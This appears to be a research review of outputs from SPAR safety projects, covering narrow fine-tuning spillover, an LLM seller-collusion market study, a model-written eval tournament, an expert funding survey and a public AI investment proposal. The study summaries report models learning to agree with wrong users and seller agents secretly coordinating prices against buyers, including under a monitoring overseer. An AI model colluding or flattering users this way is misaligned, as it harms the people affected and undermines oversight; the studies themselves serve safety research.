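In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice. They wanted the model to give bad advice about medicine but behave well everywhere else, which gave them a clear test of whether training could keep a behaviour within one subject. They had about 300 examples of good behaviour to work with, and another language model graded the answers.

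In the other experiment, the team taught a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right, so the data contained no example of agreeing with a mistake. The model got better at mathematics, but it also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. To counter this tendency, the team used examples in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities.

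Mixing the good examples into the training data was not enough to prevent the bad behaviour in either experiment. Giving them more weight could prevent it, but the model then learned less of what it was supposed to learn. The best method was a KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing its predictions on the good examples while it learns the new task. It beat more elaborate techniques, such as removing the part of each weight adjustment that conflicts with the good examples, but no method eliminated the trade-off.

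The choice of good examples also mattered a great deal. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject. This is discouraging for real use because developers may not know in advance which subjects will be affected.

The team made the same point with a simpler colour-matching task. A Gemma model learned to assign colours to points according to trigger words from seven categories, with perfect accuracy. The team then reversed some of the colours for one category, and accuracy on all the others fell to zero. Adding one trigger word from another category to the training data improved accuracy very little beyond that word, while adding five from that category also improved accuracy on categories not in the training data.

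Both main experiments used small models and data with a bias that a careful reader could have spotted. Results for the agreeable Gemma model varied widely between runs. The finding about the KL penalty is better supported, since other researchers independently found that the penalty beat mixed training on the same medical data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) has since reported a better trade-off than penalties of this general kind. Its method uses a small add-on to temporarily strengthen the unwanted trait during training, so that the model itself has less pressure to learn the trait.

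### How many of the 23 projects have a credited output

The LayerNorm paper, the compressed computation work and the study of selective generalization credit SPAR. The other two outputs, papers on variational autoencoders and spatial world models, match the roster by author and subject. The 23 projects therefore account for three of the outputs, or all five if both matches are right.

The count is a minimum because the search covered only these five projects and not the other 18, which include Elliott Thornley's work with Harry Garland on shutdownable agents. The five were not a random sample, so their success rate cannot be applied to the rest. A search could also miss work that a team had published.

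## What did the projects on model behaviour, hardware and policy produce?

The projects on model behaviour, hardware and policy, together with the two theory projects, make up the other 20 entries on the roster. Three of the 20 match public work, and a fourth probably does. One team looked for collusion among AI sellers, and another had models write test questions for one another. A third surveyed experts about which safety research deserves more money. The large team on economic risks probably produced a paper on government investment in AI.

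### AI sellers in a simulated market

Andy Liu's team studied when LLM agents collude, meaning they secretly cooperate in ways that harm others. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. The models traded an unnamed heavy metal, so that they could not rely on real prices they might know. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer.

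A session lasted 30 rounds. In each round, every seller could ask a price for one lot and every buyer could bid for one. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. The agents kept notes between rounds, and their instructions were to maximize their companies' profits. In the basic version, each seller could also send the other sellers one message per round. The prompt included no suggestion that they use the messages to fix prices.

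The team treated $90, halfway between the two values, as the competitive price. This choice is partly a convention, because all ten agents could trade at a profit at any price between $80 and $100. A price above $90 means that sellers took more than half of the gain, but they could also do that by bargaining hard on their own. The team therefore checked for signs of coordination by having another model, GPT-4.1-mini, score each seller's private reasoning from 1 (little or no coordination) to 4 (a great deal).

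The team then changed the conditions. In one version, sellers could not send messages. In another, they received a message from the CEO saying that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would "decommission" them if their margins were poor. In the oversight version, the prompt included a warning that the exchange was monitoring messages and would revoke the licence of any seller that colluded. An overseer model read the messages, and clear collusion led to tight limits on messaging for the rest of the session.

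The table gives the results for sellers running on GPT-4.1, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Profit is the total for all five sellers.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |
| Pressure from CEO | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 (200 to 593) |
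| Oversight | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $365 (258 to 481) |
| Pressure and oversight | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | $450 (326 to 579) |

The trade price intervals with and without messages overlap, so they are weak evidence that messaging helped sellers charge more. The sellers' attempts to coordinate are better evidence. With messages, their coordination scores were higher, and their asking prices stayed above $90 on average and grew more alike over the session.

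Sellers who could communicate had a lower average profit than those who could not, although those intervals overlap too. Dividing profit by the average margin over cost suggests that they sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots per session, compared with about 80 for sellers without messages. This estimate is rough because it applies one average price to every trade, but it fits the pattern of sellers holding out for high prices while buyers refused to pay. For sellers under pressure from the CEO, the same calculation gives only about 23 lots.

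The effects of pressure and oversight on prices were much clearer. Pressure raised the average price by nearly $6, and adding oversight hardly lowered it. However, the CEO's message rewarded a high average price regardless of how much the seller sold. Each seller therefore had its own reason to hold out for a high price, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers may have done so without colluding. Oversight alone lowered the price by about $4, but the oversight combined a warning with limits on messages, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered more.

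The coordination scores depend on one model's judgment. To check their consistency, the team had GPT-4.1-mini score 500 rounds ten times each. Agreement across the repeated scores was 0.948, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scores are therefore consistent, but they could be consistently wrong, and the team did not compare them with human ratings.

In a separate experiment, the average price was $91.44 when all the sellers were GPT-4.1 and $88.63 when all were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lowered its asks more readily to make a sale. These intervals also overlap. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers traded at an average of $89.37 and had the highest average profit, so mixing models did not clearly stop sellers from profiting at the buyers' expense.

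### A tournament in which models set the questions

Tests of AI models take experts a long time to write, and they stop being useful once most models get nearly everything right. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had the models write the questions instead. Each round works as follows:

1. Each model writes a piece of code and asks what it will output. It has three attempts to produce an acceptable question.
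2. A computer runs the code in isolation, and the output is the correct answer. Code that fails to run does not count.
3. The model that set the question also writes nine wrong answers.
4. Software compares the question with earlier ones by the same model and rejects near-duplicates, so that a model cannot keep using one trick.
5. All the models answer the question repeatedly, including the one that set it. Each time, they see the correct answer and three of the wrong ones in a new order.
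6. A rating system called TrueSkill compares the models' scores in pairs and updates their ranking.

The fifth step has to repeat each question because a model's answer can change with the order or choice of options. A model's score on a question is p, the fraction of its N answers that are correct. The software repeats the question until the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), is no more than 0.05. This takes about 64 answers if the score is 0.8 and about 96 if it is 0.6.

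Although the project's title on the roster mentions Elo ratings, the finished system uses TrueSkill, which records an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. All players start with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3. As results come in, the estimates move up or down and the uncertainty usually shrinks.

Relative and absolute scoring are the two ways to turn a pair of scores into a result. Suppose one model scores 0.8 on a question and another scores 0.6. Under relative scoring, the higher score wins unless the gap is below 0.05, so the first model wins. Under absolute scoring, each model passes or fails separately, with a pass mark of 0.55, so both pass and they draw. If the second model had scored 0.5, it would have lost under either rule.

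Relative scoring separated the models more clearly because it uses more of the information in the scores, but it is also noisier. If the scores of two equally good models each have a standard error of 0.05, they will differ by at least 0.05 nearly half the time, giving one model an undeserved win. Over many questions, such wins should mostly cancel out.

Six models played the 50-round main game: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four versions of Claude (Haiku 3 and 3.5, and the larger Sonnet 3.5 and 4). Sonnet 4 finished far ahead, while some of the others were too close to rank. The two Sonnet models wrote harder questions for their opponents as the game went on. Lower-ranked models sometimes did better than higher-ranked ones on individual questions. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash always correctly answered one question that Sonnet 3.5, which ranked higher, always got wrong.

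Gould and colleagues also checked whether models wrote questions that suited their own abilities. They kept only the questions on which the setter, the model that wrote them, scored above 0.55. Four of the six models did best relative to the other models on their own questions, and Sonnet 3.5 came close. Haiku 3.5 had no questions left after the filter. The filter explains part of this result, since it removes questions on which the setter did badly. But a real player could reasonably use the same strategy by checking that it knows the answer before asking.

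In a further test, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 answered only the questions from a game between the four weaker models. The questions separated the two stronger models, and the ranking barely changed when the Sonnets later joined the game and set questions of their own. This can work because a model does not need to predict the output of the code it writes, since running the code gives the answer. If the result holds more widely, people could use existing models to measure newer, more capable ones. But this was a fairly easy case, with only two stronger models from the same developer and a large gap between them.

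The experiments covered few models and only one type of task. The task is also trivial for a model that can run code, so it would not test most coding agents. Rejecting near-duplicates does not guarantee variety, and all the players could share a weakness that none of their questions tests. The team suggested other tasks that a computer can check, such as writing mathematical proofs in a formal language or code that passes a set of tests, but did not run a tournament with either.

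### Which safety research experts would fund

Joe O'Brien's project was about funding priorities. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers to rate technical work on making AI reliable and secure. All four of the project's mentees are co-authors, and one, Jeremy Dolan, is joint lead author with O'Brien. The report does not credit SPAR, so its link to the project is inferred from the matching names and subject.

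The survey opened on 21 December 2024, about seven weeks before SPAR's research period began, and closed on 4 March. The mentees may have started early, or joined after O'Brien's group had designed the survey and sent most of the invitations.

The survey divided the field into 105 areas. Respondents chose the subjects they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

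O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded. They gave 546 assessments, or about five per area. The team left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had too few ratings. The highest-ranked areas were:

| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
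| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring LLM agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

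The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, it would have dropped to sixth. The sixth area has a lower score but 16 ratings. The team says its list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 average below 4 on tractability.

Tests, monitoring and forecasting ranked highly, as did research on interactions between several AI agents, the subject of the collusion study. Theoretical work on why neural networks learn as they do ranked near the bottom. Respondents considered some security work important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Access control, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommended funding independent tests of dangerous capabilities soon, and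 larger, longer programs for security.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. The team read this as broad optimism. The result is less surprising given that the team had mainly invited people who had published on the areas in the survey, and asked them to rate subjects they knew. People who work on a problem are likely to think that it matters and that more money would help. The team acknowledged that respondents might favour their own fields, but could not check because the survey was anonymous.

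The survey also covers only part of the topic in the project's title, "Funding priorities for AI safety & governance". By design, it excludes governance and policy research, so funders cannot use it to decide how to divide money between technical and policy work.

### A proposal for public investment in AI

Deric Cheng and Justin Bullock's team on economic risks is harder to match to particular papers. In July 2025, Jacobine posted *Lead, Own, Share* (Jacobine, 2025), which links to a paper on Convergence Analysis's website, in a section labelled for SPAR's economics fellows. Jacobine is not on SPAR's roster and may have shared the paper without writing it. The label and the subject both suggest that the paper came from Cheng and Bullock's project, but Cheng describes guiding thirty fellows on economic policy at Convergence Analysis, so the fellowship may have included people from outside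 the Spring 2025 team.

The paper proposes that governments use sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, to prepare for transformative AI. Many countries already use such funds to manage income from oil and other natural resources. The proposed funds would buy shares in leading AI companies or invest in computing infrastructure and its suppliers. The public would then own part of whatever wealth AI creates, and the state would have some influence over how companies develop the technology. The paper also considers funds that cushion an economy against shocks, and compares different levels of public ownership. Its case rests mainly on comparisons with how states have managed natural resources and directed economic development.

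### Types of publication and the count

The collusion study is an ICML 2025 workshop paper. Workshops run alongside the main conference and usually accept shorter or less finished work. SKATE is a preprint. The expert survey is a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. ICML 2025 also lists it as *Expert Survey*, with "Safety" instead of "Reliability" in the subtitle, but that listing alone does not show that it was a main-conference paper. The paper on sovereign wealth funds is also best treated as a think-tank report. The LayerNorm work eventually became a main-conference paper, but none of these four is confirmed to be one.

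The search for outputs covered only these four projects. The other 16 include Diogo Cruz's project on unlearning, the review of Chinese AI, the work on soft nationalization and both projects on strategic conflict. The three hardware security projects have no confirmed publications, but the search did not cover them either.

Two outputs from the 20 projects definitely credit SPAR. All the work on the collusion study took place in the program, according to the paper, and SKATE thanks SPAR for bringing the team together and for financial support. The paper on sovereign wealth funds would be a third such output if it came from the Spring 2025 team. The expert survey would be a fourth output, but it was matched to its project through its list of authors and does not credit SPAR.
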